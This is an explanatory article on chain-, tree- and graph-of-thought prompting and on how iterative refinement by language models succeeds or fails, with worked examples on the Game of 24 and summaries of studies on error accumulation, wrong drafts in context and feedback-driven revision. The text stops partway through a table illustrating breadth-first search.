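# Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought prompting for iterative refinement

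## Iterative refinement and the three prompting structures

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and prompting means choosing the text it starts from. Chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought prompting are three ways of getting a model to solve a problem through intermediate outputs instead of answering at once. They differ in how those outputs connect. Iterative refinement is a broader term for any procedure in which a model extends or revises its own earlier output over several rounds. The prompting structure affects refinement because it determines which earlier outputs the model can use in the next round, and therefore what it can do about a mistake in the last one.

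Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced the tree structure in 2023, in *Tree of Thoughts*, and Besta, Blach and colleagues introduced the graph structure later that year, in *Graph of Thoughts*.

### What goes into a model call

In a model call, the model receives a prompt and generates a reply. The text it works from is its context, which holds any standing instructions, the user's prompt, and any earlier replies someone has chosen to include. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a function from a prompt to an answer. Its parameters don't change with use, so anything from the last call that should influence the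 next one must go back into the prompt. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because software sends the earlier turns again. The context also has a maximum length, the context window, so a long enough process eventually has to leave something out.

The harness is the code that assembles prompts and stores replies. In tree and graph prompting, it also records what the model has produced and picks the parts that go into each new prompt. The harness does this because the model may not keep track reliably. For example, van Duijn and colleagues describe models that let pieces appear and vanish between moves when playing a board game against themselves.

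A thought is one intermediate output, such as an equation, a plan or a whole draft. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "a semantic unit of task resolution". The definition is deliberately loose because the right size for a thought depends on the task. A state is the problem together with the thoughts that the next call receives.

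A model will usually give two different replies to the same prompt. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Since each token depends on the ones before it, one different word near the start can change the whole solution. Several of the methods below depend on this variation because they need different attempts to choose from.

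Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation in practice. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated each configuration 30 times and compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on a subset. The spread of results at 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. They note that most commercial providers offer no control over the random seed, or do not preserve it when their infrastructure changes.

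### Building a solution and revising a draft

"Iteration" can mean either stepwise building or draft revision. In stepwise building, each round adds a piece to an unfinished solution, and there is no complete answer until the last round. In draft revision, the first round produces a complete answer, and each later round replaces it with a new version.

Self-Refine is the standard example of draft revision. In this method, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, proposed, a single model $\mathcal{M}$ writes a draft $y_0$ for the task $x$, criticises it, and rewrites it in light of the criticism, for at most four rounds in their tests. The criticism at round $t$ is

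$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

and the next version is

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

where $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$ are the instructions and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. So the criticising call receives only the task and the latest draft, while the rewriting call receives the entire history, the idea being that the model can then avoid repeating old mistakes. Other designs supply much less. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran 12-turn conversations in which each turn after the opening one contained only the previous output and a short instruction such as "Improve it". The original task was gone from the prompt. They did this on purpose, as a stress test.

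Building an answer step by step and revising a complete draft put different demands on the evaluator, which is whatever judges an intermediate output and can be the model itself, a second model, a program or a person. In stepwise building, the evaluator has to judge a fragment and guess whether it can still lead to a solution. A complete draft is often easier to check, since one can run a program or compare an answer with a key, but someone still has to find which part of the draft is wrong.

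Most experiments with trees and graphs test how well a model builds a solution step by step. Yao and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle, small crosswords, and a writing task in which the model planned a passage before writing it. Besta, Blach and colleagues had models sort lists of numbers by splitting them, sorting the parts and merging the results, and took a similar approach to set operations and keyword counting. Their document-merging task is closer to drafting. These experiments therefore provide mostly indirect evidence on whether a tree or graph helps when a model revises the same essay ten times. Both frameworks do allow for refinement. Yao and colleagues suggest that new thoughts could come from refining old ones, and Graph of Thoughts includes refinement as a basic operation.

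### One puzzle, three structures

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once and combining them with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A convenient thought here is one intermediate equation plus the numbers that remain.

In chain-of-thought prompting the model writes its steps in one line of text. Wei and colleagues got models to do this by placing a few solved examples in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, with the working written out. Later researchers found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" often sufficed. For the puzzle, a good chain reads: 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10); 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6); 4 × 6 = 24. Yao and colleagues write each thought $z_i$ as a draw from

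$$p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

which says that it depends on the problem $x$ and on all the thoughts before it. The whole chain normally comes out in one call. If a user asks for another round, the harness adds the request to the end of the same text, and the next call receives everything written so far.

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question. No chain uses anything from another. A program must be able to match the answers to count votes, so Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. The method suits the Game of 24 poorly because a naive count treats equivalent solutions, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4)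 and (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), as different answers. *Graph of Thoughts* describes self-consistency as returning the chain with the best score, but that is best-of-n, which, unlike a majority vote, needs an evaluator.

Tree of Thoughts generates several candidate thoughts at each step, scores them, and continues from the promising ones. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10), 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 6, 9, 13) and 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13). The same model, given another prompt, then rates the chance of reaching 24 from each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The state is $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, the problem plus the thoughts on the path from the root of the tree to the current point. When the model extends 10 − 4 = 6, its prompt therefore leaves out the other two proposals. In the Game of 24 experiment, the prompt left out part of the state as well, because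 the harness extracted the remaining numbers and asked for next steps from those alone. This loses nothing useful in the puzzle, since the next steps depend only on 6, 9 and 13. In a writing task, a summary of the path could easily drop something important.

Graph of Thoughts lets a thought have more than one parent. Thoughts are the vertices of a directed graph, and an edge from one thought to another means that the prompt for the later thought contained the earlier one. Besta, Blach and colleagues did not include the Game of 24 among their use cases, so this example is only an illustration. One call receives 9 and 13 and returns 13 − 9 = 4. A separate call receives 4 and 10 and returns 10 − 4 = 6. A third call receives both results and returns 4 × 6 = 24. This last call joins two separate branches and receives only the parent thoughts that the plan assigns to it. The drawback is that somebody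 has to know how to divide the problem. Four numbers divide into two pairs in three ways, and only this division leads to 24.

### What becomes of a bad step

Suppose the model has written 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which no combination of operations can turn into 24.

In a chain of thought, a mistake stays in the context of every token that follows, though the model can still write that its current attempt isn't working and start again further down. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the chain as non-backtracking and states that early errors "inevitably" lead to worse or wrong answers. That is right for a chain that follows a fixed format of three equations and then stops, but too strong for a model that writes at length and checks its own work.

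A tree allows the harness to abandon the step. If the evaluator rates the state 10, 13, 13 as impossible, the harness discards it (pruning) or returns to an earlier state and takes a different branch (backtracking). The next prompt doesn't include the failed step, so unless the harness adds a note about the failure, the model can make a similar mistake on another branch. The method also depends on the evaluator, because the harness will discard a good state if the evaluator wrongly rates it as impossible.

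With a graph, the harness can also ask the model to rework a thought in a loop or merge it with others. Merging makes sense for outputs that are partly good, such as two summaries that each omit a different fact, but not for a step like 4 + 9 = 13, which contains nothing worth keeping. Besta, Blach and colleagues describe merging as combining the advantages of several thoughts while eliminating their disadvantages. That is the aim, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the merge is another model call and the model can copy a fault into the combined version.

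### Three meanings of consistency

Consistency across iterations can mean any of three things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

One is that quality does not fall from round to round. Madaan and colleagues found that average scores rose over three rounds of Self-Refine on three tasks. On the task of writing a sentence that includes a long list of given concepts, the average rose from 29.0 to 49.7. When the model invented acronyms, though, a new version could improve in one respect and get worse in another. An average can also rise while some individual outputs get worse.

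Another is content that stays close to the original. Javaji and colleagues measure the departure, which they call drift, by turning each version into a vector that represents its meaning and computing

$$\text{Drift}(t) = 1 - \frac{V(1) \cdot V(t)}{\|V(1)\|\,\|V(t)\|}$$

where $V(1)$ is the first version and $V(t)$ the version at turn $t$. Zero means no movement. When the instruction was to make an idea more novel, Claude Sonnet 4 ended at 0.734 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 0.384. The reference point is the first output, which is not quite the same as the task. A bad first draft that later rounds bring back to the question will register as drift, so a high score is a warning only when the first version was roughly right.

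The last meaning is agreement between repeated runs of the same procedure on the same input. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the best of the strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues compared beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each could easily have ranked them the wrong way round. Self-consistency does not guarantee this kind of agreement. It uses agreement among chains within one run, and its results varied the most from run to run among the ten strategies in that study, all of which ran on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. High agreement between runs also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since a procedure can return the same wrong equation every time.

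### Models that reason unprompted

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4 in May 2023, and models have changed considerably since. Reasoning models learn in training to write a long chain of thought, checking and correcting it, before they answer. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series reasoning models to leave out "think step by step" because the behaviour was already built in. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that asking the model to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above.

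Models with no reasoning mode switched on also write out reasoning unasked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still wrote long answers a third of the time, which makes the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting hard to measure. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought prompting compared with a polite request for the answer alone. It gained 16.0 points compared with a baseline in which the researchers began the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

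The reasoning such models write is also less linear than it looks. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) split several models' written reasoning on logic puzzles into single claims and drew an edge wherever one claim followed from or restated another. The resulting graphs contained dead ends and redundant checks of established claims. One model solved the same puzzle twice, once by a focused route and once after a diffuse search. A single chain can thus contain much of the branching and combining that tree and graph prompting impose from outside. The difference is that dead ends in a single chain stay in the model's context, whereas a harness can leave them out of the next prompt.

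## Refining in a single chain and why errors persist

The simplest way to refine an answer is to continue the same chain, which usually leaves a bad draft in the prompt while the model writes its replacement. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about how much harm this does and when good feedback makes up for it.

### Drafts and feedback as one sequence

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, use the term sequential sampling for refinement in a single chain. In parallel sampling, by contrast, the model answers the same question several times independently. In slightly simplified notation, the $n$-th answer in a sequence is a draw from

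$$y_n \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, C(y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, f_{n-1}))$$

where $x$ is the problem, $f_i$ is the feedback on answer $i$, and $C$ is whatever the harness does to the history before the model receives it. This is the formula for a chain of thought with whole answers in place of steps. If $C$ keeps everything, the process is auto-regressive. If it keeps only the latest answer and its feedback, the process is Markov. With reasoning models, the harness usually deletes or summarises the long reasoning behind each answer, so the model receives its old solution without most of the thinking that produced it.

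In Self-Refine, which later refinement loops took as their template, only the rewriter receives the whole history. Madaan and colleagues reported that it gained 5 to 40 percentage points over a single answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without any training. Yao and colleagues used a refinement loop as a baseline in the Game of 24. The 12-turn conversations of Javaji and colleagues were Markov chains in which each revision was based on the previous answer alone, without the task.

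When the feedback comes from the model alone, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction.

### How small errors add up

There is a simple argument that long chains must fail. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. The probability that all ten are right is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

so about one solution in nine survives. At 0.95 per step, it is still only 0.60.

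The calculation makes two assumptions, and both often fail. One is independence. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) starts from the more general form

$$\Pr(\text{all } K \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is right given that every step before it was. This is the chain rule of probability and needs no independence. To get $0.8^{10}$, one must add that every $p_k$ equals 0.8, so that ten right steps in a row say nothing about how the model is doing on this problem. Usually they say a lot. Imagine 100 problems where the model gets every step right on 80 and every step wrong on the other 20. Each step is right 80% of the time, and so is the whole chain. Real problem sets fall somewhere between these extremes, because some problems are easier than others.

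The other assumption is that one wrong step ruins the answer for good. Let a correct chain go wrong with probability 0.2 at each step, as before, but let a wrong chain recover at each step with probability $r$. The probability that the chain is on track after $n$ steps is then

$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+0.2} + \frac{0.2}{r+0.2}\,(0.8-r)^n$$

For ten steps, this gives the earlier 0.11 when $r = 0$, 0.35 when $r = 0.1$, and 0.71 when $r = 0.5$. These values of $r$ are only illustrations, but they show how much the forecast depends on repair.

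*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the uniform error rate too. Its argument is that a small number of key tokens carry the long-range meaning of a text, and that the rest rarely go wrong in ways that matter. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, it proposes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the two error rates. A long text can then hold together as long as $k$ grows slowly. The formula still has no term for repair, though the same paper cites routine mid-text correction as evidence against the simple model.

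Models do repair their errors, some far more often than others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-following models and found that, on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the reasoning models made more logical failures (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from them at much higher rates. On a pattern-matching logic test, the instruction-following models recovered better. Models may also be able to correct errors that they leave in place. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error in someone else's text more readily than the same kind of error in their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own mistake shrank that gap by 89.3% on average.

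It is less clear whether early or late errors do more damage. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first reasoning step weighs heavily on the final answer. By contrast, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted errors in solutions to school arithmetic problems and found that some did more damage later. Swapping an operator cut accuracy by 69.67% at the earliest position tested and by 80.80% at the last. A wrong number cut accuracy by about the same amount at step 2 (59.92%) as at step 4 (61.70%). Both papers could be right for chains of different lengths, because a late error leaves less text in which to fix it, whereas an early one can send a long solution in the wrong direction.

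An error can still hurt the final answer after the model has abandoned it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this by having the model continue chains with and without a dead end it had explored and given up on. Deleting the dead end raised the chance of a correct answer by roughly 8 to 14%. Replacing it with a short summary helped less.

### What a wrong draft does to the next answer

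In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem for whole drafts. They compared answers that 11 reasoning models wrote from scratch with answers they wrote after receiving one or two wrong solutions. The models were prompted to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), code reasoning (CRUXEval-I) and the Game of 24. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro only on the mathematics.

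The scores should be read with the selection of problems in mind. The researchers first ran the eight open-weight models on every full benchmark and took the three best on each as anchor models. They used the anchor models' wrong answers as the drafts, which kept the drafts plausible. They then kept only the problems on which the anchor models had produced at least two right and at least two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, 569 of 2,629 in MMLU-Redux and 653 of 1,362 in the Game of 24.

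The selected problems exclude those that the anchor models nearly always solve or nearly always miss, so the scores do not measure general accuracy. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on the whole of AIME 2024 and 51.9% on the ten selected problems. The drafts were also always wrong, whereas in an ordinary loop many first drafts are right, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts in the prompt generally raised accuracy by a lot. The drop they measured is therefore larger than the average drop from a round of refinement, because it reflects only bad drafts on problems that models sometimes solve and sometimes miss.

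The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the subsets, from the results of Cheng and colleagues.

| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | not run | not run | not run |
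| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

Each model answered each problem 16 times. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B got 83 of its 160 answers right from scratch but only 28 after one wrong draft. With the wrong draft, GPT-5 got one fewer answer right and Gemini 3 Pro got just as many. GPT-5 lost more on other problems, falling from 87.5% to 81.7% on the AIME 2025 subset and from 91.1% to 84.8% on HMMT 2025. More attempts with the same wrong draft did not make up the loss. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B was right fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

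Part of the collapse of GPT-OSS-20B comes from the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, the model scored 41.3% on the AIME 2024 subset after one wrong draft, compared with 17.5% when it was told to check. This was still below the 51.9% it scored from scratch, so the wrong draft still lowered its accuracy, but most of the 34-point drop disappeared. The same change made almost no difference to Nemotron-32B on AIME 2024 and lowered its GPQA score by ten points, so these results don't support a general rule about whether to ask for a check.

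#### The revised answer resembles the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the model takes from a draft. Every solution is an arithmetic expression, so it can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers as leaves and the operations joining them. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into another. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the wrong answer (13 − 9) + (10 − 4) is one relabelling away from the right answer (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

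Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to it in tree edit distance than answers written from scratch. The gap remained when Cheng and colleagues deleted the line in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft. This closeness becomes a problem when the solution is far from the draft, because the model still tends to search near it.

#### Labelling the draft as wrong

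Cheng and colleagues tested whether errors persist because the model fails to notice that the draft is wrong. They marked the draft as incorrect several times in the prompt and warned the model not to copy its final answer. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B recovered to 76.9%, still below its 83.8% from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). On MMLU-Redux, however, most models beat their from-scratch scores, perhaps because ruling out one option helps on a multiple-choice question.

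A further analysis covered only the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, the Nemotron models often did at least as well as when they started from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B reached 28.5% on AIME 2024. This selection favours the models because it keeps the attempts in which the checking went well. Recognising an error and recovering from it seem to be separate abilities.

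#### Repeated refinement and two partial remedies

In a refinement loop, where each new answer followed the model's previous one, the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B declined from iteration to iteration, while the accuracy of majority voting over independent answers from the same model rose steadily. The test was realistic in that the drafts could be right or wrong, and it shows that a loop can make a model less accurate. But Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B for it because it was among the worst affected models, so the result doesn't show that loops generally reduce accuracy.

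Two methods clean the context before the final answer. In rewriting, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the new draft in the prompt. In filtering, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, uses that strategy to pick out the useful steps, and then solves the problem with only those steps. Filtering was more reliable. On GPQA, it brought Qwen3-32B to 58.4%, about the same as the 57.6% it scored from scratch, while rewriting left it at 27.0%, below the 34.2% it scored with the untouched draft. On HMMT 2025, however, rewriting took GPT-OSS-20B slightly above its from-scratch score and filtering did not. Both methods at least double the computation and still rely on the model's judgement of the draft.

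The other remedy was training. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with incorrect ones, to reuse a draft it judged correct and otherwise start over without referring to it. With one wrong draft, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, about what the untrained model scored when the instruction to check was removed. Gains on the other three mathematics sets were between 2 and 7 points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

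### Why the model stays near its last attempt

Gu and colleagues found that parallel sampling beat sequential sampling on both mathematics and programming problems, and applying the same vote or selection to the answers in a sequence did not close the gap. They conclude that lost exploration is a main cause. When a model had its own earlier answers in the prompt, it thought for much less time, and its new answers resembled the old ones more than independent answers resembled each other. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with almost the same argument, when the right answer was 735. Prompt length does not seem to explain the gap. Putting up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before programming problems hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which was 62.2% without the extra text and 63.2% with the most.

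Small code models behave similarly. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that when a model was given its failed program, between 33% and 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% when it retried without seeing that program. Larger models copied about as much as smaller ones, but copying hurt their results less because their failed programs were better starting points.

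In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested the parts of a repair prompt separately. They used Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a mathematical proof, so failed attempts could be identified with certainty. The general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B had four tries at each of 167 difficult problems. When the prompt mentioned an earlier failure without showing it, the model solved 33. Adding its own failed proof cut this to 18, and also adding the compiler's error message raised it to 40. With a failed proof of a different theorem in place of its own, the model solved 42, and copying of its own failed proof fell from 16.6% of samples to 0.6%. The harm therefore came from seeing its own attempt at the same problem, not from seeing bad proofs in general.

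The error message helped mostly on 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated Lean syntax, which the message exposed. It did not help DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs, which solved 14 of 137 problems with its failed proof in the prompt and 12 with the message added. Repair showed no advantage over a fresh attempt in any of the tests.

### When revision in a chain works

Several recent systems improve substantially over a few rounds when something reliable checks each draft. *ATLAS* (2026) translates compiled programs back into a compiler's intermediate code. The share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% in the first draft to 94.5% after five rounds of feedback, then levelled off at 95.0% after seven. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), the share of successful plans rose from 81.67%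 to 90.83% over three rounds, with larger gains on hard problems. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found correction with external resources more stable than correction without them.

Improvement over the first draft, however, combines the effect of feedback with the effect of trying again. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, separates the two. After a failed first attempt, some retries received the previous solution and advice drawn from a judge's reasons for rejecting it, while others started again from the original task. The informed retries succeeded 66% of the time and the fresh ones 39%. Of 119 cases with a failed first attempt, a single informed retry solved 94 and a single fresh one 67. By the tenth attempt, the informed retries' lead had shrunk to seven cases.

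This looks like the reverse of what Li and Li found, but the feedback was different. The judge in DecompGym rejected 64 of the fresh retries at one stage of the checks, 63 of them because the model had claimed an optimal solution without proving it. A model that starts over from the same task description tends to make the same unsupported claim. The judge's reasons point out a requirement it keeps missing, just as the Lean compiler's messages pointed out Qwen's outdated syntax. Feedback probably helps most when it supplies information that a fresh attempt would also lack. A model can also learn to use such messages. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) builds compiler feedback into how its prover revises whole proofs, whereas Li and Li gave the feedback to models without further training.

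Some models often fail to correct a draft even when they are given an exact list of its errors. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as including certain phrases and meeting an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 99.8% success and Claude Opus 5 with 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, reached 17.4%. Size was a poor guide to success, since Llama 3.1 8B (75.8%) did better than Qwen3 32B (56.0%). When Llama and another model revised the same drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama led by at least 42.5 points in every pairing.

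In that study, models in failed runs often reproduced an earlier draft exactly, and a model that had done so once was much less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues then deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and its feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating themselves but did not reliably raise final success. The result shows that clearing the history doesn't fix a model that handles the current draft badly, though a long history may still be harmful.

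#### Revision without outside feedback

When a model has only its own judgement to go on, each revision can fix a wrong answer or break a right one. The change in accuracy is the share of answers fixed minus the share broken. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured both for five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They found the clearest gains on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on these problems without breaking any right answers. On multiple-choice questions from the reasoning benchmark BBEH, the same model fixed 12.75% of its answers and broke 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

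Gains were larger on the parts of BBEH where answers were easier to verify. This fits the results with outside feedback, since a model that can check a formula line by line can give itself the kind of feedback a compiler would provide. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling several answers, so the gains may partly reflect the extra computation.

Revision can correct an answer or make it worse, so a harness can decide case by case whether to accept the new one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) argues that such a gate must outperform both always keeping the first answer and always revising it. Uncertainty about the first answer is a weak signal for this decision, because an unsure model may revise and still be wrong.

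Formatting can also distort these measurements. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks under two prompts and found apparent effects of revision that came from unreadable answers rather than from reasoning. The first prompt tended to cut answers short, so the revised version often contained no readable final answer and counted as wrong, which made revision appear harmful. With a repaired prompt, the remaining unreadable answers were mostly first drafts, so revision appeared helpful.

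More rounds of unaided revision don't seem to add much. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tracked up to five passes on one question set and found that the benefit levelled off immediately. Revising another model's answers did no better in the long run, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

Combining revision with independent chains looks more promising. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small models write eight solutions, criticise and correct each one four times, and then vote. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.2%, against 49.8% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% against 29.4%. However, each round of revision takes three calls per solution, so the full procedure needs 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote needs eight.

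The evidence conflicts on whether sequential refinement beats parallel self-consistency at equal computation. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that it did on several open-weight model families, including GPT-OSS. The final answer was chosen by a vote that gave more weight to answers with lower entropy, those the model was more certain about. Gu and colleagues found the opposite on different models with a plain majority vote, and Cheng and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-20B get worse as it refined. The three studies used different prompts and different ways of choosing the final answer. These differences could be enough to explain the disagreement, given how much one instruction changed GPT-OSS-20B's results on the AIME problems.

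## Tree of Thoughts: generating, scoring and selecting steps

Voting over finished chains, or picking the best of them, can't correct a chain that went wrong on its first line. Tree of Thoughts instead chooses among candidates at every step, and how much this helps depends largely on how often the evaluator is right.

### Four design choices

Yao and colleagues break the method into four decisions that a designer makes for each kind of task: how large a thought is, how the model generates candidates, how the evaluator judges them, and what order the search follows.

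A thought should be small enough that the model can generate several sensible, varied versions of it, and big enough that an evaluator can judge where it leads. A single token is usually too small to evaluate, and a whole book is usually too long to generate coherently. Yao and colleagues used one equation for the Game of 24, a word or two for crosswords, and a paragraph-long plan for a writing task.

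The generator can sample candidates independently, using the same prompt each time, or propose a list of them in one reply. Yao and colleagues recommend independent samples for long, open-ended thoughts such as plans, because two paragraphs will rarely be the same. Independent samples of short thoughts such as equations would often be duplicates, which a model writing a list can avoid because its earlier proposals are in the context.

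Neither approach guarantees variety, and the evaluator has nothing to choose between if all the branches amount to the same idea. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* notes that models tend to fill such lists with a few highly probable ideas, often making them less varied than independent samples. Independent samples can cluster as well. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) collected eight responses to each of several creative-writing prompts and counted how many were meaningfully different. At a temperature of 0.5, a tree with one level of branching averaged 1.97 distinct responses out of eight, fewer than the 2.31 from plain chain-of-thought prompting. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the tree's average to only 2.78. When the harness instead gave each branch its own explicit starting point, such as a particular audience to write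 for, the average was 4.24 even at the lower temperature.

The evaluator can value each state separately or vote across several. To value a state, the model reasons briefly and returns a number or a label. In the Game of 24, it tries a few quick sums, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, and rules out cases such as 1, 2 and 3, which are too small. To vote, the model compares several states in one prompt and picks the most promising. Yao and colleagues used votes for writing because comparing two plans for coherence is easier than scoring either one. A vote only orders the states in one prompt, so it can't rank a state against one on a distant branch. With both methods, the harness can repeat the call and combine the results, which takes more compute.

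The last choice is the search order. Breadth-first search advances all surviving branches one level at a time. Yao and colleagues used it for problems with solutions of three steps or fewer. For crosswords they used depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then returns to an earlier state.

### Breadth-first search on 4, 9, 10 and 13

The breadth-first version has two main settings, the number of steps $T$ and the breadth $b$, which is the number of states kept after each step.

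1. Start with a set $S_0$ that contains only the problem.
2. Ask the generator for next thoughts from every state in the set, and collect all the extended states as candidates $S'_t$.
3. Ask the evaluator to score every candidate.
4. Keep the $b$ candidates with the highest scores as the new set $S_t$ and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $T$ steps are complete, then have the model write the final answer from the best surviving state.

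For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues set $T = 3$, because combining four numbers takes three equations, and used breadths up to 5. The evaluator judged each candidate three times. The table shows a possible first round for 4, 9, 10 and 13 with a breadth of 2. The candidates and verdicts are made up, but the column on whether 24 is still reachable is correct. "Sure" counts as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.

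| Candidate | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Score | Is 24 still reachable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 6 | Yes: 4 × (10 − 4) | kept |
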